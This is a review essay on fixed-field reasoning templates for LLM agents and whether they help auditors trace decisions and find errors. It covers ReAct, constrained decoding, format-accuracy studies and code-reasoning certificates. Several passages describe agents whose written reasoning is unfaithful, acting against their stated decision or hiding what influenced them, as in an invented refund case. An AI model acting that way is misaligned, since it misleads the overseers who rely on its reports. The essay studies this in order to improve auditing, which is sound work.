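# Structured reasoning templates for LLM agents: their effects on auditability and error detection

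## What a reasoning template is and which errors it might expose

A reasoning template is a fixed set of named fields, one for each reasoning step, that a language model must fill in before or while it acts. A typical template has fields for an observation (the facts of the case), an assessment (what those facts imply), and a decision. Templates matter most for agents, which are systems in which a language model takes actions (such as paying a refund, editing a file or sending an email) as well as writing text, because someone may later need to find out why the agent took an action. Filled fields might make that easier, and perhaps make the agent more careful too, but they might do neither and only give a tidy explanation for a decision the model reached in some other way.

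Reasoning templates borrow from human work, where examiners mark to a rubric and admissions officers apply a written policy. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) points out that developers can give a language model similar instructions but have no general way to verify that the model followed them. A template is one response to this problem, since it has the model write out its procedure, which a reader can then compare with the instructions.

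### Agents, traces and written reasoning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as models with access to tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, which they use to pursue a goal with little human help. The tools and the code that connects them to the model are called scaffolding. At each turn, the model writes a tool call, made up of a tool's name and inputs. The scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or stops.

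The trace is the stored record of such a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, counts everything from the run as part of the trace, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a page of developer documentation, gives nearly the same list. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked" while the database contains no reservation. A trace therefore combines a log of what the tools did with the model's own account of what it was doing, and the two are not equally reliable as evidence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends treating the model's account as a claim to test. The advice also applies to template fields,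 because the model writes those too.

Auditability is how well someone can establish from the trace alone what an agent did, on what grounds, and whether it followed its rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor must then determine what happened, in what context, whether the agent complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

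Nian and colleagues also prove a small result that poses a problem for template designers. If a rule depends on some piece of information and no relevant step in the record includes it, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a reviewer cannot tell from a refund record whether the refund came too late if the purchase date is missing. Even when reviewers can see all of an agent's events, they still have to reconstruct which ones mattered for a given conclusion, as Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER*.

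Error detection is narrower than auditing. It means noticing that a run contains a mistake and, where possible, identifying the step where it occurred. The reviewer may be a person or a judge, which is a language model that reviews another model's trace or answer.

Much of the reasoning in a trace is chain of thought, text in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got ordinary models to write such text by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought by default, often separate from the visible answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning, high up until ground and dry until drowned. A model without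 reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then explains, line by line, how a sugar cube fits. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing the coffee bean.

The sugar-cube explanation came after the answer, so it cannot have produced the answer. It therefore lacks faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning produced the decision. Reasoning that comes first is more likely to be faithful but isn't guaranteed to be, since researchers have found chains of thought that leave out what swayed the model. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that the literature most often uses "faithfulness" to mean logical consistency between a text and the question or steps before it. A chain of thought can be consistent in this sense and still have played no part in the decision.

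### From ReAct to fixed fields

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is a prompting method and an early precursor of the agent template. In it, a language model alternates between thoughts, written as free text, and actions, such as a Wikipedia search. After each action, the environment returns an observation.

At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ, made up of every observation and action so far, and chooses its next action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all possible text. An action from *L*, called a thought, doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It only extends the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), and later actions can draw on it.

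One of Yao and colleagues' sample questions asks for the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. In its first thought, the agent plans to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. Its first action is a search, and the observation is the opening of the Wikipedia article. Looking up "eastern sector" then leads it to the High Plains, a search for the High Plains returns two regions of that name, and a search for the American one gives the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. A reader can follow these steps without knowing anything about the model. Yao and colleagues counted that as a benefit, and suggested that people could also correct an agent mid-run by editing its thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed that interleaving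 thoughts and actions explained ReAct's performance, which is a separate question from whether the runs are readable.

A template with observation, assessment and decision fields resembles the ReAct loop. For an auditor, the main difference is who writes the observation. ReAct's observation comes from the environment and is as reliable as the tool that returned it, whereas the template's observation is the model's own summary of what it has read, which can be wrong.

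ReAct's thoughts are also free in form, and in tasks with many actions the model decides when to write one. A ReAct agent can therefore make a payment without first comparing the date with the deadline. A template can require the agent to fill in a field for that comparison before paying, though this constrains only the format of its output. Developers can request the fields in the prompt or enforce them with constrained decoding, which blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format.

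A template can also include a field for the agent's decision. A ReAct agent has no such field, so a reader has to find its choices in its prose. According to *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), anyone judging such a choice must first identify the alternatives and the criterion the model applied. A decision field at least makes the choice itself easy to find. It also adds a second statement of what the agent is about to do, alongside the tool call, and the two may not match.

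Templates can have more than three fields. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of how models apply written rules to cases, includes a template with lines for a rule or condition, the evidence, the judgment on that condition with any exceptions, and what the judgment contributes to the decision. The model fills in these lines for each condition it finds, then aggregates the results. The field names don't indicate which conditions apply or whether they hold.

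### A refund request, filled in five ways

The following example is invented, though Anthropic sketches a similar task in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A shop gives refunds up to 30 days after purchase, and its policy mentions no exceptions. A customer bought a kettle on 2 March and requests a refund on 10 April. That is 39 days later: 29 to the end of March and ten in April. The agent can look up the order, read the policy, send messages and pay refunds. Filled in correctly, the template reads:

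> Observation: The order record gives a purchase date of 2 March. The customer requested a refund on 10 April. The policy allows refunds up to 30 days after purchase.
>
> Assessment: 39 days have passed. This exceeds the limit of 30, so the request is not eligible.
>
> Decision: Refuse the refund.

The agent then sends a polite refusal and pays nothing. In the four faulty runs below it pays.

| Error | Observation | Assessment | Decision | Action |
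|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | Purchased 12 March, requested 10 April, limit 30 days | 29 days have passed, so the request is eligible | Refund | Pays |
| Invalid step | Purchased 2 March, requested 10 April, limit 30 days | 39 days have passed, so the request is eligible | Refund | Pays |
| Action mismatch | Purchased 2 March, requested 10 April, limit 30 days | 39 days have passed, so the request is not eligible | Refuse | Pays |
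| Unrecorded cause | Purchased 2 March, requested 10 April, limit 30 days | 39 days have passed, but a goodwill exception is reasonable | Refund | Pays |

The shop loses the price of a kettle in each of these runs, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by the outcome alone. The runs differ in where the reviewer has to look for the error.

A false entry is a field that states something untrue about the world or the input. For example, an agent might misread 2 March as 12 March and then reason correctly from the wrong date. Someone who reads only the template will approve it, because only the order record shows the mistake.

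An invalid step is a field that does not follow from the fields before it. Here the reviewer needs no outside record, because 39 and 30 are both on the page. Lee and Hockenmaier call the two properties groundedness and validity, and illustrate the difference with the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The statement is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps have established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, since those premises lead to 1955.

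In an action mismatch, the agent's action differs from the decision it wrote. For example, all three fields are correct and the decision is to refuse a payment, but the agent makes the payment anyway. A reviewer who stops at the decision field will conclude that the agent properly refused. The payment appears in the log of tool calls and in the shop's accounts.

An unrecorded cause is something that influenced the decision but appears in no field. Suppose the customer's message was furious, and the agent would have refused a calm customer with the same dates. The anger influenced the decision, but the template mentions only goodwill. A careful reviewer may well object that the policy contains no goodwill exception, which makes the assessment an invalid step too. But the obvious fix, adding a line to the policy that rules out goodwill, wouldn't change how the agent responds to anger. And if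 the shop did allow discretion over late requests, every field could be true and every step permitted. The trace would still include the angry message as part of the input, but nothing would show that it had affected the decision.

Mistakes can also leave the outcome unchanged. An agent that misreads the purchase date as 1 March will count 40 days and still be correct to refuse the refund. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues on such grounds that the accuracy of final answers reveals little about the process behind them. This matters to the shop because the same misreading could lead the agent to deny a refund that the policy allows to a customer whose purchase is 30 days old.

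### Three claims about templates

People who recommend written reasoning for agents tend to make several claims at once. Yao and colleagues, for example, claimed that ReAct improves performance, makes runs easier to diagnose, and lets people inspect the "decision basis" of the model's actions. The corresponding claims for templates are that they reduce mistakes, make mistakes easier to find, and show why the agent acted. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

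To test whether templates reduce mistakes, one could run the same model on the same cases with and without the template, then compare how many late refunds it paid and how many valid ones it refused. This comparison needs another control, because telling a model to fill in a field for every condition also tells it to consider every condition, which might help by itself. *RGDT-Bench* therefore uses three sets of instructions. The first does not explicitly require the model to cover every condition, the second requires it to do so in free prose, and the third requires it to do so in the template's fields. Only the difference between the second and third measures the effect of the format.

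A template could fail that test and still be useful. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a typed record that an agent's system must write before it makes any lasting change, such as storing a memory or clearing a plan. The paper states that the record does not make the underlying model more correct, and compares it to a flight recorder, which makes it possible to investigate a crash but does not fly the aircraft. It specifies an evaluation but does not carry it out, so it has not shown that the record helps in this way.

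Evidence that templates help people find errors in an agent's trace afterward has to come from reviewers. An experiment could plant known errors in traces, give some reviewers the templated version and others free prose with the same content, and measure what each group finds, how long it takes and how often it raises a false alarm. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* sets a similar standard for a proposed AI assistant to auditors. The assistant should find injected faults that simpler checks miss, and its users should reach correct conclusions faster without deferring to its summaries. The results would need to be broken down by type of error, because an overall detection rate would hide differences between types. For example, a template might help reviewers a great deal with invalid steps, which they can check from the trace alone, and not at all with causes the trace doesn't record.

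The most ambitious claim about templates is that they show why the agent acted. Testing this requires intervention, because reading a completed template cannot establish it. The basic test, from Nwadike and colleagues, is to change a step that should affect the result and see whether the result changes. In the refund case, one would replace "39 days" with "29 days" in the assessment, change the conclusion about eligibility to match, and let the agent continue. If the agent still refuses the refund, the assessment was not driving the decision. If it pays, the assessment did have an effect, though other things may have had one too. Finding those other influences requires changing the input, for instance by replacing the angry message with a calm one while keeping the dates the same, and checking whether the decision changes without any field mentioning the reason.

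Nwadike and colleagues think written reasoning can still serve as evidence when it is imperfectly faithful, and that researchers should measure and improve its faithfulness. How much faithfulness matters also depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A reviewer can establish from the order record and the payment log that the shop paid a refund nine days too late, without knowing how the model reached its decision. But to predict what the agent will do with the next angry customer, the reviewer needs to know why it paid.

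## How a template is enforced and what the format costs in accuracy

Developers can ask for a template in the prompt, block any output that departs from it, or train a model to produce it. Researchers disagree about whether these methods make the model reason worse. If they do, a shop that adds a template to make its refund agent easier to audit may also get more wrong refunds. Nearly all the evidence comes from models answering single questions in mathematics, science or logic, usually with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, rather than from agents at work.

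### Requests, masks and training

The simplest way to enforce a template is to ask for it in the prompt. This works with any model, but the model may ignore the instruction. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) for output in a set format, and only 55.7% of the replies were valid. Some systems do much better by checking each reply and asking again when it is malformed. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a logic system that sends the model the error message from the failed check. Only 34 of its 4,085 replies needed this.

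Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. Before the run, constrained-decoding software turns the template into a map of states, each with a list of the tokens that may come next. The program then repeats the same steps for every token:

1. It looks up which tokens the template allows at this point.
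2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is the mask.
3. It adds up the probability left on the allowed tokens, a total called *Z*, and divides each allowed token's probability by *Z* so that they again sum to one.
4. It picks a token and moves to the next state.

Suppose the decision field in the refund template allows only "Refund" or "Refuse", and treat each word as one token. The model gives "Refuse" a probability of 0.5, "Refund" 0.3, and "Given", the start of a longer sentence, 0.2. The mask removes "Given", so *Z* is 0.8, "Refuse" rises to 0.625, and "Refund" rises to 0.375.

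In Lee and colleagues' tests, masking raised the share of valid replies to 92.2%. A reply is still invalid if it hits its length limit before the last field closes. Masking also doesn't check whether the contents of the fields are true. A mask that requires a date in the observation field will accept either 2 March or 12 March, and all four faulty refund runs described earlier would pass.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the format. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI combines fine-tuning with constrained decoding in GPT-4o, and that other researchers have trained a model to write semi-structured reasoning by default. Training on one format may not carry over to another. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, a markup language, on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano,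 its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 percentage points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think its training had concentrated on JSON, the format of named fields that most software uses to exchange data.

### Why the order of fields matters

Most language models write from left to right, so each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written. If the decision field comes first, the model must choose "Refund" or "Refuse" before it has written that 39 days have passed. The assessment then comes too late to affect the decision, as the explanation did in the sugar-cube riddle.

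Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured how much accuracy two models lose when they must give the answer before the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, lost up to 67% of its accuracy. LLaDA, a diffusion language model that starts from a blank text of fixed length and first fills in the positions it is most confident about, lost at most 14%. On the hardest arithmetic problems, LLaDA settled its answer at about step 203 of 256, even though the answer came first in the text. When Yu and colleagues made it write from left to right, it settled its answer at about step 13.

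Developers can fail to notice that a model is writing its answer before its reason. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a mode that guaranteed valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply on one task. Programs that read JSON generally ignore field order, so a reviewer's screen might well show the reason on top, and the reviewer would have to check the raw output to see which the model wrote first.

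*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a reasoning template called STAR stopped helping once the prompt required the conclusion before the reasoning. The logic system in *Prove What You Can* avoids this problem by starting every structured part with a free-text reasoning field. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary chain of thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

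### The dispute over lost accuracy

Tam and colleagues argued in a 2024 study that formats harm reasoning. They tested five models, all since superseded, with several wordings of each prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% right in ordinary text and 49% when the prompt specified JSON fields. Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. Claude 3 Haiku fell the most, from 87% to 23%, but 60% of its JSON replies on this test had syntax errors, so its drop is weak evidence about reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no such errors, so its drop is stronger evidence. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON sometimes improved accuracy.

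Will Kurt disputed the result in a blog post. According to Yuan and colleagues, he reran the tests on the same datasets, found that structured output improved accuracy, and blamed the original finding on prompts that were not equivalent across formats. Yuan and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions. They ran GPT-4o on eight datasets in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, varied the wording of the instructions, and found no effect of format on accuracy in 43 of 48 scenarios.

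The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each counted at two significance thresholds. Format had a statistically significant effect in two of the 24 at the 0.05 threshold and three at the 0.1 threshold, about as many as chance would produce if format had no effect. But some of the tests could easily have missed a real effect. On a dataset about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON, and even that difference was not significant. The study also found that smaller models were more sensitive to format, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios.

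*The Format Tax* covers more models and separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight and four closed-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. The models answered in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with a reasoning field before the answer on the reasoning tasks. The format tax is defined as accuracy in free text minus accuracy in the required format.

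On the three reasoning tasks, accuracy fell significantly in 72 of the 144 combinations of open-weight model, task, format and masking, and rose significantly in four. The average loss per model ranged from about 1 to 9 points. Writing quality also fell when the models had to produce LaTeX. Stripping out the markup before grading barely changed the scores, so the judge wasn't simply penalizing the markup's appearance.

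When a format was requested but not enforced, three of the four closed models did slightly better with it than without it, by 1.2 to 2.5 points on average. The fourth, the older gpt-5-nano, lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues can't tell why the newer models didn't lose accuracy, because the developers don't disclose how they trained those models.

Some of the gains look like real help from the template. Two of the closed models improved by up to 13 points on the logic puzzles, and most of the free-text failures in a sample the researchers read were reasoning mistakes. When answering in free text, the open model olmo3.1-32b guessed without giving any reasoning on 16% of the puzzles, and a required reasoning field prevented this. A field can therefore make a model do work it would otherwise skip, and templates that require evidence use the same idea.

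### Whether the mask is to blame

Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy more than constrained decoding did, although constrained decoding had seemed the likely cause because it interferes with the model's choice of words. They kept the prompt fixed and switched the decoding mask on and off. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it when the prompt asked for the format but the mask was off. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

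Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reached a similar conclusion with eleven open models and also offered a proof. They hold the prompt, the required format and the reasoning fixed, and assume that the mask allows the correct answer. At each token of that answer, the mask divides the model's probability by a number no greater than one, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall.

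The proof depends on what counts as correct. In the refund example, the mask raised the probability of the exact word "Refuse" from 0.5 to 0.625. But if every reply starting with "Given" would also have refused the refund, the unmasked model would have refused 70% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the masked one. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer outside the required format as wrong. This makes sense when software can't read such an answer, but it makes the mask look better at improving accuracy than it is. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% without the mask to 86.7% with it, mostly because of formatting rather than better arithmetic.

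The proof relies on the mask allowing the correct answer, and a template may not allow it. If the right response to a refund request is to ask for a receipt, a decision field limited to "Refund" and "Refuse" guarantees a mistake. The proof also covers only the answer, with the reasoning already written. A fully enforced template masks the reasoning fields too, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could help or hurt accuracy.

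Other results are less favorable to masking. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, a noisy 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, while merely asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Schall and de Melo report in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* that constrained decoding often helps base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but frequently hurts instruction-tuned models on generation tasks. I don't think these results support a typical figure for the loss, so the safest approach is to compare accuracy with and without the mask on the model that will do the job, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* advises.

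### Long templates and limited room

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a format reduces accuracy depends on how much of the model's ability the task already uses. The study used 100 hard competition problems and three main kinds of prompt. One briefly asked the model to think step by step. Another required a long JSON template with fields for restating the problem, listing known values, naming likely pitfalls, checking each step and more. The third asked for the same content in prose, which separates the effect of the format from that of the extra instructions, much as the free-prose condition in *RGDT-Bench* does.

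| Model | Brief request | Same content in prose | Long JSON template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's score collapsed because Fan had capped replies at 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of its JSON replies. With a cap of 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its result with the brief request. GPT-4o-mini never hit the original cap, and a higher cap raised its score only to 36%, so its result is better evidence that filling in a long template can crowd out reasoning.

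The evidence that the long template doesn't lower Sonnet's accuracy is weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later reran the long template, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its results in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes this to a change in the service that runs the model. Even if that is right, a developer using the same service would still get the worse results.

Shorter templates reduce accuracy much less. With one reasoning field and one answer field, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%, about the same as or better than with no template. This also explains why Lee and colleagues found no loss in Haiku, since their template was about that short. With only an answer field, GPT-4o fell from 56% to 17% because the template left no space for reasoning. A template with observation, assessment and decision fields is closer to the short template than to the long one, though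 none of these studies tested exactly those fields.

Letting the model reason freely before it formats its answer recovers most of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then rewrite the answer in the required format. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and reduced it in two. Turning on a separate reasoning phase before the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11. Fan got a similar recovery by asking for free reasoning followed by JSON in one reply.

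This remedy can mislead an auditor because the template's fields contain a rewrite of the original reasoning, and the rewrite can drop a mistake or add one. Tam and colleagues saw such conversions introduce occasional errors. A developer who uses this method should keep the original text in the trace alongside the converted version.

Agents face a related problem because they act through tool calls. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer as a tool call, the model generally wrote the call without reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. An agent that must call a tool at every turn needs a place to reason first, either in a template field or outside the call.

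### Structure snowballing

Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested a template in a setting closer to an agent's, where a model tries to learn from its own failures. Qwen3-8B answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, it wrote a diagnosis that it could read before trying again, up to five attempts in all. In the baseline, the diagnosis was free text. In the other condition, constrained decoding forced it into two fields, an error type and a rule for correcting the error. The five available error types were looking in the wrong place, failing to link two facts, inventing a fact, reasoning badly and formatting the answer wrongly.

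Accuracy fell from 50% with free text to 38% with the template. Twenty-three questions were solved only with free text, and 11 only with the template. Zhou's test compares those two numbers: (|23 − 11| − 1)² / (23 + 11) ≈ 3.56, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.059. If the template made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence for a drop is suggestive but not conclusive.

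In 96 of 100 cases, the model's first diagnosis was a formatting error, and in 58 cases it repeated that diagnosis through all its attempts. Zhou calls this pattern "structure snowballing". The model focuses on the format of its answer, fails again, and treats the failure as another formatting problem.

Zhou's result calls for caution. Zhou tested one small model on 100 questions, choosing 55 that the free-text method had solved after at least one failure and 45 that it had never solved. The free-text baseline's score therefore depends largely on this mix. The baseline also scored 50 in the comparison rather than 55, so either the runs or the scoring can shift by several points, and the whole effect is only 12 points.

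The scorer also rejected some correct answers because of their formatting. One question asked over how many centuries some dwellings were built. The model answered "Three", but the scorer expected "three centuries". The template's diagnosis of a formatting error was correct, and its rule to write "Three centuries" fixed the answer. In the free-text version, the model recognized that its answer was right in substance but repeated "Three" and failed again. An unknown share of the 96 formatting diagnoses must also have been correct.

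The experiment also cannot show that constrained decoding caused the drop, because the two conditions differed in the fields and the list of error types as well as the mask. Zhou did not try simply asking for the same template without the mask. Field order may have contributed too, because the model had to name the type of error before describing what had gone wrong.

One log that Zhou prints contains a well-formed but misleading diagnosis. The question was whether the band Lawson or American Music Club has more members, and the correct answer is Lawson. On its second attempt the agent answered "Lawson", but the scorer marked it wrong, apparently because the scorer had picked up the three dots in an earlier phrase about the required format. The completed template then listed a retrieval error and suggested that American Music Club probably had more members. Despite this, the agent answered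 "Lawson" again, and the scorer accepted it. Someone who read only the template's fields would conclude that the agent had looked in the wrong place and then corrected itself, although its answer was right both times.

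## Requiring evidence before a conclusion

An agent can call tools between fields, so a template can change what the agent reads as well as what it writes. Suppose the observation field of the refund template asks for the purchase date and the number of the order record that contains it. An agent that hasn't opened the record must either open it or make up a number. Most of the format experiments described earlier could not show this effect because they gave the model everything it needed in the prompt.

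Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested the idea at Meta on agents that answered questions about how a program would behave. The agents could search and open the program's files but could not run it. One agent reasoned in free form. The other was given a template, which Ugare and Chandra call a certificate, and only the prompt enforced it.

### The parts of a certificate

The main task was to compare two patches (sets of code changes) meant to fix the same bug. They count as equivalent if every test of the program gives the same result, pass or fail, with either one. Running the tests would settle the question, but someone would first have to set up a working environment for each program. That becomes a lot of work when developers need many such comparisons to train a model.

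The certificate for this task has five main parts:

1. **Definitions.** The template states what "equivalent" means and which tests count.
2. **Premises.** The agent writes what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. **Claims.** For each test, the agent predicts whether it will pass with the first patch and traces the code to explain why. It does the same for the second patch and marks the two outcomes as same or different.
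4. **Counterexample.** To answer "not equivalent", the agent must name a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. To answer "equivalent", it must explain why no such test exists.
5. **Conclusion.** The agent applies the definition to its claims and answers yes or no.

The agent looks for evidence because its claims require it. To explain what a function does during a test, for example, the agent should find and read that function and any others it calls.

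A second template, for finding bugs, also structures the search. Before opening a file, the agent writes a hypothesis, the evidence for it and a confidence level. Afterward, it writes what it observed, with line numbers, and whether this confirms, refutes or refines the hypothesis. For each final prediction, the agent must cite a claim about a specific place in the code, and for each claim, a premise about the failing test.

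### A function named format

One pair of patches comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Both try to fix its two-digit formatting of years before 1000. The first uses a function called `format` to pad the year to four digits, then keeps the last two. The second takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100 and pads it to two digits. For the year 476, both seem to produce "76".

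The free-form agent concluded that the patches were equivalent because it assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function. The agent with the certificate searched the file and found that Django defines its own `format` at line 340. Python looks for a name in the current file before checking its built-in functions, so the first patch calls Django's version, which expects a date. Given the number 476, this function stops with an error because it can't find a day of the month to read. The first patch therefore fails the test, and the second passes.

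The search exposed a false entry that the free-form agent had made. It is less clear which template field prompted the search. The record of this run has headings for method definitions and framework semantics, but the patch template that Ugare and Chandra print has neither. The run may have used a different version of the template that specifically asked the agent to look up definitions. A general request to trace the code might not have been enough to prompt the search.

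### Results on code

For the first experiment, Ugare and Chandra assembled 170 difficult pairs of patches that various agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of bugs in Python projects. They included many pairs that look alike but behave differently, and took the correct answers from test runs. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 78.2% of the pairs correctly when it reasoned in free form and 88.8% when it used the certificate.

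Most of this gain came from fewer false alarms, and little of it from finding hidden differences like the one in the Django case. The published percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. With the certificate, Opus got 93 of the equivalent pairs right, up from 78, and 58 of the non-equivalent ones, up from 55. The counterexample field may explain the drop in false alarms, since an agent that has to name a failing test can't report a difference on a vague suspicion.

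The second experiment used a random sample of 200 patches from one agent, half of them correct. The task was to decide whether each patch was equivalent to the known fix. The other two experiments tested answering questions about code and finding bugs.

| Task | Model | Free form | Certificate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10 → 28 |
| 200 agent-written patches | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 20 → 38 |
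| 200 agent-written patches | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% | 21 → 43 |
| 15 code questions | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11 → 20 |
| 15 code questions | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 18 → 25 |
| 90 bugs to locate | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% | not given |
| 90 bugs to locate | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% | not given |

The code questions come from RubberDuckBench, which Chandra helped to build. Experts wrote the grading criteria and two language models applied them. There are only 15 questions, so Opus's 8.7-point gain amounts to a little more than one full answer. Sonnet may not have gained at all, because Ugare and Chandra give its free-form score as 84.2% in their table and 85.3% in their text.

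The bugs come from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects that other researchers built earlier. The agent sees a failing test and gives up to five ranked predictions. A bug counts as located only if the predictions cover every place the developers changed to fix it. Opus located 43 bugs with the certificate and 39 without it, while Sonnet located 27 with it and 28 without. When only the first prediction counted, Sonnet located 15 bugs with the certificate and 18 without it.

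The certificate's benefit is consistent only for Opus, although Ugare and Chandra describe it simply as consistent. They suggest the benefit may level off when a model is already strong. That fits the results on code questions, where Sonnet's free-form score was higher than Opus's, but not those on bug finding, where Sonnet started 12 points below Opus and still gained nothing.

*Select-then-Solve* (2026) also found that structure helps stronger models less, except on tasks that need outside information. On a programming test, chain of thought raised Qwen3-30B's score from 18% to 64% but lowered GPT-5's by 15 points. On GAIA, where the model has to find information, ReAct raised GPT-5's score from 28% to 72%. If this pattern holds for templates, fields that require a strong model to consult a source should help it more than fields that only organize its thinking.

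### Careful traces with wrong answers

Ugare and Chandra scored only the final answers, because checking each step would have required experts. They acknowledge that an agent can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Their results therefore don't show that the completed certificates were accurate or that a reviewer could rely on them.

They also write that an agent with a certificate "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but their own error analysis contradicts this. An agent can fill a field meant for evidence with a plausible but unsupported sentence. On the 200 agent-written patches, Opus sometimes assumed what a function did without fully tracing it, despite the template's instruction to trace. When the source code of an outside library was unavailable, it guessed what a function did from the function's name. In other cases it noticed a real difference between the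 patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. On the 170 difficult pairs, about half of the 19 remaining errors were differences in behavior that the agent had missed.

An agent can also be thorough and still be wrong. One code question was whether a program needs its check for an empty build directory. The agent traced five functions, found a real situation in which the directory could be empty, and concluded that the program needs the check. It missed that code further on already handles this situation, so the check is unnecessary. The answer scored 57%, and Ugare and Chandra cite it as a case where deeper reasoning made the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

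The template for code questions includes a field for evidence that would exist if the opposite answer were true, but the field did not lead the agent to the missing code. A reviewer could check all five functions in the trace, find nothing wrong and approve the answer. Only someone who knew about or looked for the function the agent never mentioned would notice the error.

### Added effort or added structure

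Agents with the certificate took 1.4 to 2.8 times as many steps as free-form agents. The certificate might therefore help only by making the agent take more steps, in which case an instruction such as "trace every test before you answer" might work just as well.

The study had no arm in which the free-form agent put in as much effort as the other agent. Both could take up to 100 steps, but the free-form agent stopped after about ten on the difficult pairs, and its prompt had no instruction to continue. The study also has no equivalent of the middle condition in *RGDT-Bench*, which requires the same content in free prose.

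Some of the results suggest that extra effort alone does not improve scores. On the 200 agent-written patches, Opus scored 87.5% in a single call that included the full text of the modified files. When it could use tools and explore freely, it took about 20 steps and scored 87.0%. Exploration improved its score only when the certificate guided it.

The results on code questions, by contrast, suggest that the certificate's main effect may be to prolong the search. In free form, Sonnet took about 18 steps and scored higher than Opus, which took only 11. With the certificate, Opus took 20 steps and passed Sonnet's score, so the model that had been stopping early was the one that improved. This is only weak evidence because it compares two different models.

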